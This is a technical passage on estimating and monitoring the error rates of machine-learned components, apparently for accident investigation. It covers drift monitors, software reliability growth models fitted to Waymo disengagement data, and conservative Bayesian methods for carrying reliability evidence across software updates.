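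The simplest method estimates the error rate from the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it gives a confidence of 90%, and likewise at every other level. A calibrated model's expected error rate is the average of one minus its confidence. If it gives 99% on 900 inputs and 80% on another 100, we expect 9 + 20 = 29 errors in 1,000 inputs, or 2.9%.

This requires the model to stay calibrated on the new inputs, and calibration was the first property to fail in Kopanitsa's four systems. If the model is right on 97% of the 900 confident answers, the true error rate is 4.7%, but the estimate is still 2.9%. The unlabelled data does not reveal the gap. Under concept shift, the model receives the same inputs and gives the same confidence as before, so the estimate does not change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring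 methods, describes comparing a model's current outputs and confidence with those from an earlier period. This comparison can show that the outputs have changed, but not whether they have become wrong.

Another approach measures how far the field inputs have moved from the training data. *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation* (Aslansefat, 2023) develops one such method, SafeML, for safety analysis, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the procedure. While the component runs, SafeML collects recent inputs in a buffer and compares their distribution with that of the training data. For brightness, it would compare the share of images below each brightness level in the two sets. If the distance between the distributions is below a threshold, the system accepts the component's answers. Otherwise, it calls in an operator.

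To turn a distance into an error rate, engineers can measure both on several labelled datasets and fit a curve. They must then assume that the next shift will raise the error rate as much as past shifts of the same size. In SafeML's early tests, accuracy fell as the distance grew, but this will not hold for every shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images they had blurred, moved sideways or scribbled on. To a person, moving the digit looks like the least harmful of these changes, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than their limit of ten percentage points.

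The distance can also stay small when the error rate has risen. A few overturned lorries among thousands of ordinary images barely affect it, and concept shift may not affect it at all. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) notes that SafeML relies on a human in the loop for such conditions. DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that choosing the threshold "remains a challenge".

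Some newer monitors track how often models disagree with one another on unlabelled inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) says earlier versions of this approach gave no guarantee against false alarms when a shift was harmless, and proposes a method meant to provide one. But models trained on the same outdated examples can agree on wrong answers.

A small number of true labels makes these methods much safer. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label most of the data and true labels to correct its bias. Suppose the component has a 2% error rate on 10,000 field inputs when measured against the other model's labels. On 200 inputs with true labels, its error rate is 3.5% against the true labels but 1.5% against the other model's. The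 other model's labels understate the error rate by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4%. This correction works even if the other model is poor, although the estimate is then less precise. The 200 inputs must be a random sample from the same period as the 10,000.

### Monitoring with labels

Frequent checks for drift cause false alarms. If a company labels some field cases every week and applies a 5% significance test to each new sample, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if nothing has changed.

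Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that the company can check as often as it likes. The monitor calculates an upper limit for the error rate at release and, as labels arrive, a lower limit for the error rate in the field. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The limits are wide enough to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level, such as 5%.

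A monitor may raise no alarm even when the error rate has doubled. In one of their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at five percentage points, so a rise from 1.5% to 3% would count as harmless. When conditions keep changing, the monitor also tests the average error rate since monitoring began. After 50 weeks at 1.5% and ten weeks at 3%, that average is only 1.75%. An investigator should ask what tolerance the company used and how long the monitor had been running.

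Prinster and colleagues' WATCH tests for a change in the pattern of errors instead. For each new labelled case, it compares the size of the model's error with the errors on a reference set and places an imaginary bet that the pattern has changed. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 100 is at most 1%. If the company sets the alarm at that point, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore also at most 1%.

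WATCH also runs a monitor on the inputs alone, which helps identify the kind of drift. If the inputs have shifted but reweighting the reference cases accounts for the new errors, WATCH adapts and raises no alarm. If both monitors react, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work. If WATCH raises an alarm about the errors but detects no shift in the inputs, that suggests concept shift.

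In tests with artificial concept shifts on three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled cases to raise an alarm, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor needed 537, 603 and 803. At 100 labels a week, WATCH would take just over one week to raise an alarm on the first dataset, and the other monitor would take more than five. But WATCH's alarm shows only that something has changed, so the investigator still has to estimate the new error rate.

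### How long detection takes

Small increases take a long time to detect with any method. For a single test planned in advance, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from p₀ to p₁, the number of labelled cases needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

By this calculation, telling 3% from 1.5% takes about 525 cases, or more than five weeks at 100 a week. If the component handles 10,000 cases a week, it will have made nearly 800 extra errors by then. A monitor that allows constant checking usually needs more cases. Larger increases can be detected much faster, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

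The labels may also arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes typically took one to three days to learn for the deterioration model and two to eight weeks for the diagnostic model. With an eight-week wait, the company would need more than 13 weeks to detect the doubling.

Choosing which cases to label can save more time than a better statistical test. Suppose the miss rate at night doubles from 6% to 12%, while night is still 10% of exposure. The overall rate rises only from 1.5% to 2.1%, and detecting that takes about 2,860 random cases, or 29 weeks of labelling. If the company labels only night-time cases, it needs about 123, which takes just over a week. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) similarly warns that averages can hide a decline in subgroups of patients.

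Correcting the average does not necessarily help those subgroups either. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on US veterans' surgery records from 2013 and tested them on the following ten years. Updating the models to keep predictions accurate overall sometimes narrowed the gaps between racial groups and between men and women, and sometimes widened them.

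### What an investigator can recover afterwards

If nobody was monitoring the component, the investigator can still measure its error rate at the time of the incident, as long as the operator stored the inputs and outputs. The investigator draws a random sample from that period, has people label the inputs without seeing the component's outputs, and compares the resulting error rate with the one from the release test.

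Say the release test had 150 errors in 10,000 cases, and the investigator finds 30 errors in 1,000 stored ones. The error rate has risen from 1.5% to 3%, with a 95% range for the increase of about 0.4 to 2.6 points. Splitting both sets by stratum then helps to explain the rise. The last two columns show two samples with the same total:

| | Release test | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 6 of 600 (1%) | 24 of 900 (2.7%) |
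| Night | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Total | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

In sample A, the component performs as well as before within each stratum, but more of the obstacles appeared at night. In sample B, the mix is the same but the component performs worse by day, so either the daytime inputs have changed in a way this split does not capture, or the right answers have changed. To check for concept shift, the investigator can have people relabel the old release test by today's rules. If the component's original answers now score worse, the right answers have changed. It is also worth rerunning the release test on the preserved component. A different score would suggest that the configuration had changed after all, and the investigator would then need a paired test between versions.

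The sample has to be random. Many cars save recordings only after hard braking or a collision, so the recordings overstate how often some errors occur and omit others, such as failures to react to an obstacle that the car then passed. Hospitals often have better data. For three of its radiology algorithms, the Mayo Clinic keeps the outlines that staff have corrected by hand, and Cook and colleagues use these to investigate failures. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has called normal, which would reveal missed disease but not false alarms.

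Some labels are misleading because people acted on the component's output. If a sepsis warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

The investigator also has to decide how long a period to sample. If the error rate rose steadily from 1.5% to 3% over six months, a sample from the whole period would give about 2.25%, which is too low for a crash at the end of that period. A sample from the last two weeks would be closer but might contain too few cases. For very rare failures, even a long period may not be enough. If a component fails once in 100,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no failures, which rules out only rates above about 0.3%.

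## Software reliability growth models and what they predict for learned components

A frequently updated component may have hundreds of recorded failures but only a handful from the version that was running at the time of the incident. Software reliability growth models use the whole record by fitting a curve to the failures of successive versions and extending it to estimate the current failure rate.

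Engineers began developing software reliability growth models in the 1970s for conventional programs under test. When an input triggers a fault in the code, programmers find and remove the fault, testing resumes, and the next failure usually takes a little longer to occur.

### Models with a fixed stock of faults

The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that the program starts with N faults and that each causes failures at the same rate φ. The total failure rate is then Nφ at first and falls by φ with every fix. Before the i-th failure, the programmers have removed i − 1 faults, so the rate is

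λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

Nothing changes between failures, so the failure rate is constant and the wait for the next failure is exponentially distributed with mean 1/λᵢ. The analyst estimates N and φ by choosing the values that make the observed waits most probable. If N is 100 faults and φ is 0.01 failures an hour per fault, the program fails on average once an hour at first, once every two hours after 50 fixes, and once every ten hours after 90.

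The model's other assumptions are that faults cause failures independently of one another, that testing resembles real use, and that programmers fix each fault immediately without introducing a new one (Yim, 2025, *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*).

The Goel–Okumoto model describes the same process as a smooth curve over time. Let a be the expected number of faults at the start and m(t) the expected number of failures by time t. Each failure removes one fault, so a − m(t) faults remain on average. If each of them causes failures at rate b, new failures arrive at the rate

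m′(t) = b(a − m(t))

The number of remaining faults therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, which means that it decays exponentially, from a at the start to a·exp(−bt) at time t. This gives the expected number of failures and the failure rate:

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

λ(t) = ab·exp(−bt)

Suppose the same 100 faults each cause 0.01 failures an hour. After 200 hours, exp(−2) or 13.5% of them remain, and the program fails 0.135 times an hour.

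Suppose an update adds 20 faults of the same size. The failure rate rises to 0.335 an hour, but the model's forecast stays at 0.135 because it depends only on past failures. The expected number of failures in the next ten hours is 3.2 instead of 1.3. Even three failures would not be clear evidence of a change, since the old version would have three or more in ten hours about 14% of the time. After 50 hours the expected numbers are 13.2 and 5.3, a difference that is easy to detect. A fault tree for an accident in the first few hours after the update would use a failure rate 60% too low.

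### Faults of different sizes and fixes that fail

Real faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research suggesting that faults' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, so a few faults can cause most failures. Testers tend to find those few first, so early fixes reduce the failure rate a lot and later ones only a little. A model that assumes all faults have the same failure rate will therefore predict too much improvement.

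Other models relax the assumption of equal faults, or the assumption that every fix works:

| Model | Failure rate | Main difference from Jelinski–Moranda |
|---|---|---|
| Littlewood | Falls by less with each fix | Each fault has its own failure rate |
| Musa–Okumoto | λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt) | Each failure reduces the rate by the same proportion, not the same amount |
| Duane | kc·t^(c−1), with c below 1 | The expected number of failures follows a power law, k·t^c |
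| Littlewood–Verrall | Random, but tends to fall with each fix | A fix can fail or make the program worse |
| Goel–Okumoto with imperfect fixes | φ(N − p(i − 1)) | Each fix works only with probability p |

*Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) contrasts the Jelinski–Moranda model, in which each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount, with Littlewood's, in which later fixes lower it by less. The Musa–Okumoto and Duane models have no total number of faults, and failures continue forever at an ever lower rate. In the Littlewood–Verrall model, the failure rate after each fix comes from a probability distribution that shifts towards lower values as fixes accumulate. Most fixes therefore lower the rate, but any one may raise it.

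The choice of model matters most for long forecasts. If a Goel–Okumoto curve and a Musa–Okumoto curve both start at one failure an hour and fall to 0.135 after 200 hours, then at 400 hours the first gives 0.018 failures an hour and the second 0.073, four times as many.

Analysts can also use a change-point model, which lets the curve change on a known date, such as the date of an update. Inoue and Yamada, in *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, applied one to a Windows program in which testers found 39 faults in 21 days. After day 17, the project changed its tester and added staff. In the fitted model, each day of testing after the change counted as about four days before it.

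This model would need changes to handle software updates. It describes a change in how fast testers find existing faults, so it can't represent an update that adds new ones. It also estimates the size of that change from later failures, which haven't happened yet when the update arrives.

### A worst case for any mix of faults

In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield showed how to put an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how large the faults are. They extended the result in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002).

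A fault with failure rate λ has a probability of exp(−λt) of causing no failure during t hours of use. If it causes one, the programmers remove it. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore

λ·exp(−λt)

Very large faults contribute little because someone has almost certainly found them, and very small ones contribute little because they rarely cause failures. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e·t) and e is about 2.718. With N faults, the expected failure rate can't exceed

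N / (e·t)

For 100 faults and 200 hours, the limit is 0.184 failures an hour, compared with 0.135 in the Goel–Okumoto example. The limit holds for any mix of fault sizes.

This limit no longer holds after the update that adds 20 faults, because the true rate is then 0.335. The new faults have had no use, so their limit must be calculated separately, using only the exposure since the update. Forty hours after the update, the limit is 100/(e × 240) for the old faults plus 20/(e × 40) for the new ones, or 0.337 in total, while the true rate has fallen to about 0.225. Right after the update, the formula gives no limit, because the new faults could be of any size.

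The limit applies to the average over many such programs, so a single program can exceed it. A fault with a failure rate of 4/t has about a 2% chance of surviving t hours unnoticed, and if it does, it adds 11 times as much to the program's failure rate as the formula allows for one fault. The formula also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, that fixing one fault doesn't affect the others, and that programmers fix each fault after its first failure. If each fault causes d failures before they fix it, the limit becomes N·d/(e·t). With two failures per fault, the limit doubles to 0.368.

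Even a program with a single fault needs 368 million hours of use before the limit on its failure rate falls to one failure in a billion hours. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would reach that total in about a year, provided no update during that year added a fault.

### Waymo's disengagements

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, and the software changes while the data are collected, so researchers thought growth models were a natural fit. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, argued that proving one unchanging version safe through testing would take an infeasible amount of driving.

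In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tested eight growth models on 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months. After each disengagement, each model used the record so far to forecast the median distance to the next one, which is the distance the car had an even chance of exceeding. The Goel–Okumoto forecasts were relatively optimistic (too many miles), while the Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall forecasts were relatively pessimistic.

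The researchers used a graph called a u-plot to check which forecasts were right. A growth model gives a probability for every possible distance, for example a 10% chance of a disengagement within 800 miles. When the next disengagement happens, the analyst records the probability the model had given to a disengagement by that distance. If the model is well calibrated, 10% of these numbers will be below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on, which puts the u-plot on a diagonal line. An optimistic model produces too many small numbers because disengagements happen earlier than it predicted.

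Most of the models turned out to be systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated.

The same graph can be used to correct later forecasts, which is called recalibration. If disengagements that a model gave a 10% probability have happened 25% of the time, the analyst changes the model's next 10% forecast to 25%. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made the Musa–Okumoto forecasts slightly more pessimistic.

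A model can be well calibrated and still make vague forecasts, so the researchers also compared how much probability density each model had given to the distances that occurred. After the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models did about equally well, and better than the recalibrated Goel–Okumoto model, which was still too optimistic. At the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the rate is constant from then on, the median is about 69% of the average, so a median of 7,500 miles implies an average of one disengagement every 10,800 miles.

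The test is limited by its data. Waymo reported only monthly totals of disengagements and miles, but the software needed the distance between one disengagement and the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed each month's disengagements at random, assuming a constant rate within the month, and repeated this to see how much the results changed. Because an average month had about ten disengagements, most of the distances the models had to forecast came from this random placement. The monthly totals also can't show a sudden change within a month, such as one caused by an update.

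The researchers' main warning was that, even with perfect data, a good forecasting record gives little confidence in the first forecast after the latest change, because that change may have broken the trend. That forecast is usually the one that matters for a safety decision. They recommended growth models for planning road tests, not for deciding whether a car is safe.

### Four companies and a second look

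From December 2017, the companies had to report the exact date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used the first two years of dated reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They treated disengagements as a Poisson process whose rate per mile could change with the date, and multiplied that rate by each car's reported mileage. They tried the Musa–Okumoto model, Gompertz and Weibull curves, and a spline (a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data) for the shape of the trend.

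| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated trend per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | About 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | About 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | About 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | Constant at about 0.6 |

Hong, Min and colleagues concluded that the technology was improving overall. They also found no sign that disengagements per mile differed among a company's cars. We would expect similar rates if the cars shared the same software.

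The trends are less certain than they look. All of Pony AI's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so the evidence for the starting point of the hundredfold improvement is very weak. For Waymo, the three simple curves fitted almost equally well, but the spline fitted clearly better, so the true rate probably did not decline smoothly.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same 479 disengagements, now in a public collection described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). They estimated a constant monthly percentage change for each company. They also allowed for overdispersion, meaning that monthly counts vary more than a Poisson process would produce. For Waymo, the variance was about twice the Poisson value.

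With that correction, Waymo's estimated decline was 2% a month, with a 95% range from a 5% fall to a 1% rise. Over two years, that range extends from a 70% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor in such a case rather than reporting progress. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, both clear improvements, while Zoox's stayed flat.

They suggest that clustered months, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes could explain the extra variation. Updates that raise and lower the failure rate would also produce extra variation, and a smooth trend fitted to such data could hide them.

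### Newer uses

Researchers have since tried growth models on other learned systems, mostly with laboratory data. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues (2025) altered images to fool a neural network that classifies small photographs, counted its mistakes and retrained it repeatedly. Growth models tracked the number of mistakes better when they included the type and strength of the attack and the training settings. Accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered during retraining, which a model that assumes steadily improving reliability can't reproduce.

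Pan and colleagues describe another study that injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and localisation software. Separate models for each part fitted the data less well than a model in which an error in one part raised the error rate of the others. A fault tree that used separate growth curves for two connected parts would therefore treat their basic events as independent when they aren't.

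*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the Goel–Okumoto formula for language model agents, which work through a task in steps. It models an agent as finishing the task, failing or carrying on at each step. If failure is rare compared with success, the probability that the agent has finished the task within t steps follows the curve 1 − exp(−bt). The curve rises because the agent has had more time to finish, not because anyone has removed faults, so a good fit would not be evidence that the agent is becoming more reliable.

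A growth model for agents in real use would need a record of failures, the number of tasks or tool calls, and the version in use. Pan and colleagues found no public record of this kind. Incident reports aren't enough because they don't show how much the agents were used.

Yim studied seven years of outages in machine learning services with billions of users. Developers may update such services daily or weekly, and Yim argues that reliability growth models that assume a fixed number of faults don't suit these services because each update can both add and remove faults. Outages became much less common over the seven years, but there were long periods when their frequency rose or stayed level.

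Yim forecast the monthly number of outages without modelling faults. Over six years, an AI model trained on many kinds of time series had an average error only 1.3% lower than that of a simple average of the previous six months. In the last two years, when outages were more stable, simple averages did better than the AI model. Anyone who proposes a growth model for a frequently updated component should therefore show that it forecasts better than a recent average.

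In the last three years, Yim's records linked only 2.9% of outages to machine learning, compared with 11.3% to data and 18.6% to experiments, although more than half had no classified cause. A growth curve for the whole service would therefore reveal little about the learned component.

### Do the assumptions hold for learned components?

A learned component has no obvious number of faults. Suppose a perception system misses 500 of 10,000 test obstacles. Engineers could count these misses as 500 faults, or as a dozen if they group them into types such as "cyclists in rain". Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults, so the first count makes it about 40 times higher than the second. Models that don't use a total number of faults, such as Musa–Okumoto, avoid this problem but still assume that the failure rate declines smoothly.

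Fixing a learned component also differs from fixing code, because retraining can change the component's answers on any input, while correcting a line of code usually affects only the cases that depend on it. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair in the growth-model sense, but the update in the earlier paired test would count as 300 repairs and 200 new faults at once. The Littlewood–Verrall model allows for a fix that raises the failure rate, but it still assumes that failure rates tend to fall in a regular way.

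The timing of fixes also differs. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, each fault is fixed as soon as it causes a failure, so the failure rate falls after every failure. A car company usually collects many failures and releases one update for all of them, so the rate stays the same through dozens of failures and then changes in a single step.

A changing environment can create or hide a trend. A company that comes to trust its cars more may send them to harder streets, where they disengage more often even though the software has improved. Companies also test in different environments, so ranking them by disengagement rate is unreliable. Zoox's higher rate, for example, may partly reflect its testing in downtown San Francisco. The same problem arises for language models, whose reliability depends on the individual user according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*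 (2026).

Another problem with disengagements is that they depend on the human driver as well as the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes without consequences. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention.

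Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles and its driver takes over in 95 of them. After an update it gets into only 50, but the driver now trusts the car and takes over in 40. Disengagements fall by 58%, while unhandled dangerous situations double from five to ten. Using the disengagement rate as a safety target could make this worse, because a company can lower the rate by telling drivers to intervene less.

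### Can forecast accuracy settle the question?

Supporters of growth models can reasonably reply that the assumptions were never literally true for conventional software either, and that choosing a model by how plausible its assumptions seem has not worked well. It is better to run several models on the same record and see which ones forecast accurately, which *Software reliability prediction* (Brocklehurst, 1995) called multi-modelling. Zhao and colleagues adopted this approach for self-driving cars because outsiders know so little about how these systems learn. If a model has made hundreds of well-calibrated forecasts, it doesn't matter much whether anyone can count the faults.

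This answers the objection about faults, but not the one about updates. Most of the 528 forecasts for Waymo concerned the next disengagement in an ordinary month. An investigator often needs a forecast for the first miles after a particular update, and a model that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for those miles.

With release dates and exact mileages, the investigator could test those forecasts separately. For each update, the model gives a probability that the first failure would come as early as it did. If the model is well calibrated, about four out of 40 updates should have a probability below 0.1. Ten or more would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time and would suggest that the model is too optimistic just after updates.

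Even this test could miss a rare but very bad update. Suppose that one update in 40 multiplies the failure rate by ten, and that all versions see equal use. The bad version adds only one early failure to the test, but it causes 10/(39 + 10), or about 20%, of all failures. An investigator who starts from an accident is therefore much more likely to be examining the bad version than someone who picks a version at random. The trend for typical updates will underestimate that version's failure rate.

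### When a growth model can supply a rate

A growth model can reasonably supply a basic event's failure rate when failures are frequent, updates are small and numerous, and the environment is fairly stable. A warehouse robot that drops several parcels a day and gets a minor software update every week is a good example. The investigator should fit several models, recalibrate them, and report the range of their estimates. Once the current version has failed often enough to estimate its rate directly, that estimate should replace the forecast.

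The recorded failures must also be the ones that the basic event describes. Waymo's estimate of 7,000 to 8,000 miles does not give the probability that perception misses an obstacle, because drivers take over for many other reasons and don't take over after every miss. It could be useful elsewhere in the tree. If a car detects its own failure and asks the driver to take over, the rate of such requests shows how often the driver has to respond. The analyst would need to separate these requests from takeovers that drivers initiated.

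An accident investigator usually also has data on failures that happened after the accident. A curve fitted to failures from before and after the accident is safer than a forecast because it doesn't extend beyond the data. However, it smooths over sudden changes, so if the version running at the time of the accident failed unusually often and the company replaced it within days, the curve will underestimate that version's failure rate.

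Analysts should not take a component's failure rate from a growth model just after a full retraining, a change of underlying model or a move to a new city. Growth models are also unsuitable for very rare failures such as fatal crashes, which are too few to show a trend. In these cases, direct tests of the current version are better evidence, even if they leave wide uncertainty.

The forecast can still serve as a starting belief about the new version, to be updated with that version's own results. Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider this use appropriate and suggest using the forecast in conservative Bayesian inference. They name two practical obstacles. The investigator would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the record and add the dangerous situations that drivers missed. The model would also need to have proved well calibrated at high confidence levels, such as 99%, which researchers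 have rarely checked. Even among 528 forecasts, only about five should fall outside a 99% limit, which is barely enough to tell whether the true level is 99% or 98%.

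## Carrying evidence from an earlier version to a later one

A version that ran for only a few days may have too short a record to show how often it fails, while the version before it may have a long one. The investigator then has to decide how much of the older version's record applies to the newer one.

If a component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) were 0.001, its chance of handling n randomly chosen demands without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 1% at about 4,600 demands. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat 4,602 failure-free demands as grounds for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. This assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the test inputs are representative of real use.

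Under the strictest rule, evidence from before an update no longer counts. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it fair to call this too harsh, because small changes rarely ruin a reliable system. The old record is still relevant after an update, but less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

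### Required test miles

Resetting the count is most costly when failures are very rare. In 2013, US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality, since a car that only matched human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far. Zhao and colleagues compared this figure with the results of conservative Bayesian inference. The last column assumes an invented fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day:

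| Method | Fatality-free miles | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 15 months |
| Conservative Bayesian, strong prior belief | 69 million | 4 months |
| Conservative Bayesian, weak prior belief | 476 million | 26 months |

Under the strict rule, the company could not update the cars at any point during that time.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Few people can justify a complete prior, and the answer depends heavily on the prior when a test produces no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

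The assessor has to supply three numbers to get the figures above. The first is a target failure rate, ε, which Zhao and colleagues set at one hundredth of the human rate. The second is the assessor's confidence, θ, that the car already meets the target, which was 90% for the strong belief and 10% for the weak one. The third is the lowest failure rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

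In the worst case, a car that meets the target only just meets it. A car that misses the target is only just worse than the claimed limit p, because a much worse car would probably have had a fatality during the test. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is therefore

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With the strong belief, the odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Clean driving for 69 million miles roughly doubles the odds. With the weak belief, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold to reach 19 to 1.

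The saving of 206 million miles thus comes entirely from the 90% belief, so the assessor needs evidence for that belief, such as simulations or checks of the simpler safety systems behind the learned ones. Failure-free driving also can't support any claim stronger than the target, because the assessor has given no reason to think the car could be better than that.

The formula treats every mile as an independent trial, but a car that crosses the same quiet junction 1,000 times has not had 1,000 independent chances to fail. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic, because when trials are dependent, software with a high pfd may still be very likely to pass a long test.

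### When the new version is probably no worse

Regulators already accept arguments that support a new product by comparing it with an older one. A new medical device can reach the US market through a simplified process if it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what conclusions such arguments can support when the assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new system is no worse than the old one.

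They calculated the mean pfd, which is the number a fault tree needs. It is the chance of failure on a random demand, averaged over everything the assessor thinks possible. Suppose the assessor knows that the old pfd is p and has confidence c that the new one is no higher. In the worst case, a new system that is no worse is exactly as good as the old one, and a new system that is worse fails every time. The mean is then

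c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.95, this is 0.051, or 51 times the old pfd. Almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt, because the assessor has stated nothing that rules out the updated component failing on every demand, even though no engineer expects an update to cause that.

A short test does rule it out. By the same method, the worst-case mean falls to 0.0028 after ten demands without a failure and to 0.00102 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, however long the test, because a new version that is no worse than the old one may be exactly as good. To get below 0.001, the assessor needs reason to believe that the old version might have been much better than 0.001.

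High confidence can hide the same problem when there is only one version. Bishop and colleagues show that if an assessor can say only that the pfd is below 0.001 with 99% confidence, the mean could be as high as 0.011. Putting 0.001 into the fault tree would ignore the 1% chance that the pfd is higher.

### Why the old version's estimate is an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might use everything known about the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the prior for the new version's, then update it with new tests. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this method is optimistic, although it looks cautious because it gives the new version no credit for being better.

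Suppose the old version's pfd is 0.0001 with 90% probability and 0.1 with 10% probability. If the assessor uses these figures for the new version and then sees 100 demands without a failure, a pfd of 0.1 becomes almost impossible, since a component that bad would complete 100 demands without failing only about three times in 100,000. The estimated mean pfd falls to about 0.0001.

Now suppose the update would reduce a pfd of 0.1 to 0.01 and leave a pfd of 0.0001 alone. The new version can't be worse than the old one, but the update can leave a bad component still bad and harder to detect, because a component with a pfd of 0.01 has a 37% chance of surviving 100 demands. The clean run is therefore much weaker evidence that the pfd is 0.0001, and the correct mean is 0.00049, nearly five times as high.

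The error grows with the length of the test. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the worst-case mean after 100,000 demands without a failure is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times what the shortcut gives.

The shortcut also fails if the new version is worse. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the more data the assessor has on the old system, the more slowly the estimate approaches the new failure rate. Suppose the old version failed ten times in 100,000 demands, and the new one fails ten times in its first 10,000. The combined estimate is one failure in 5,500 demands, although the new version fails once in 1,000. According to the same paper, it is better to estimate how much the change altered the failure rate.

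### How a good old record can lower confidence in the new version

Salako and colleagues combined clean records from both versions and found that, as the old version's clean record grows, the number of clean miles the new version needs first falls, then rises without limit. In three of their calculations, the old record was most helpful at about 500 million clean miles, and a longer record reduced confidence in the new version.

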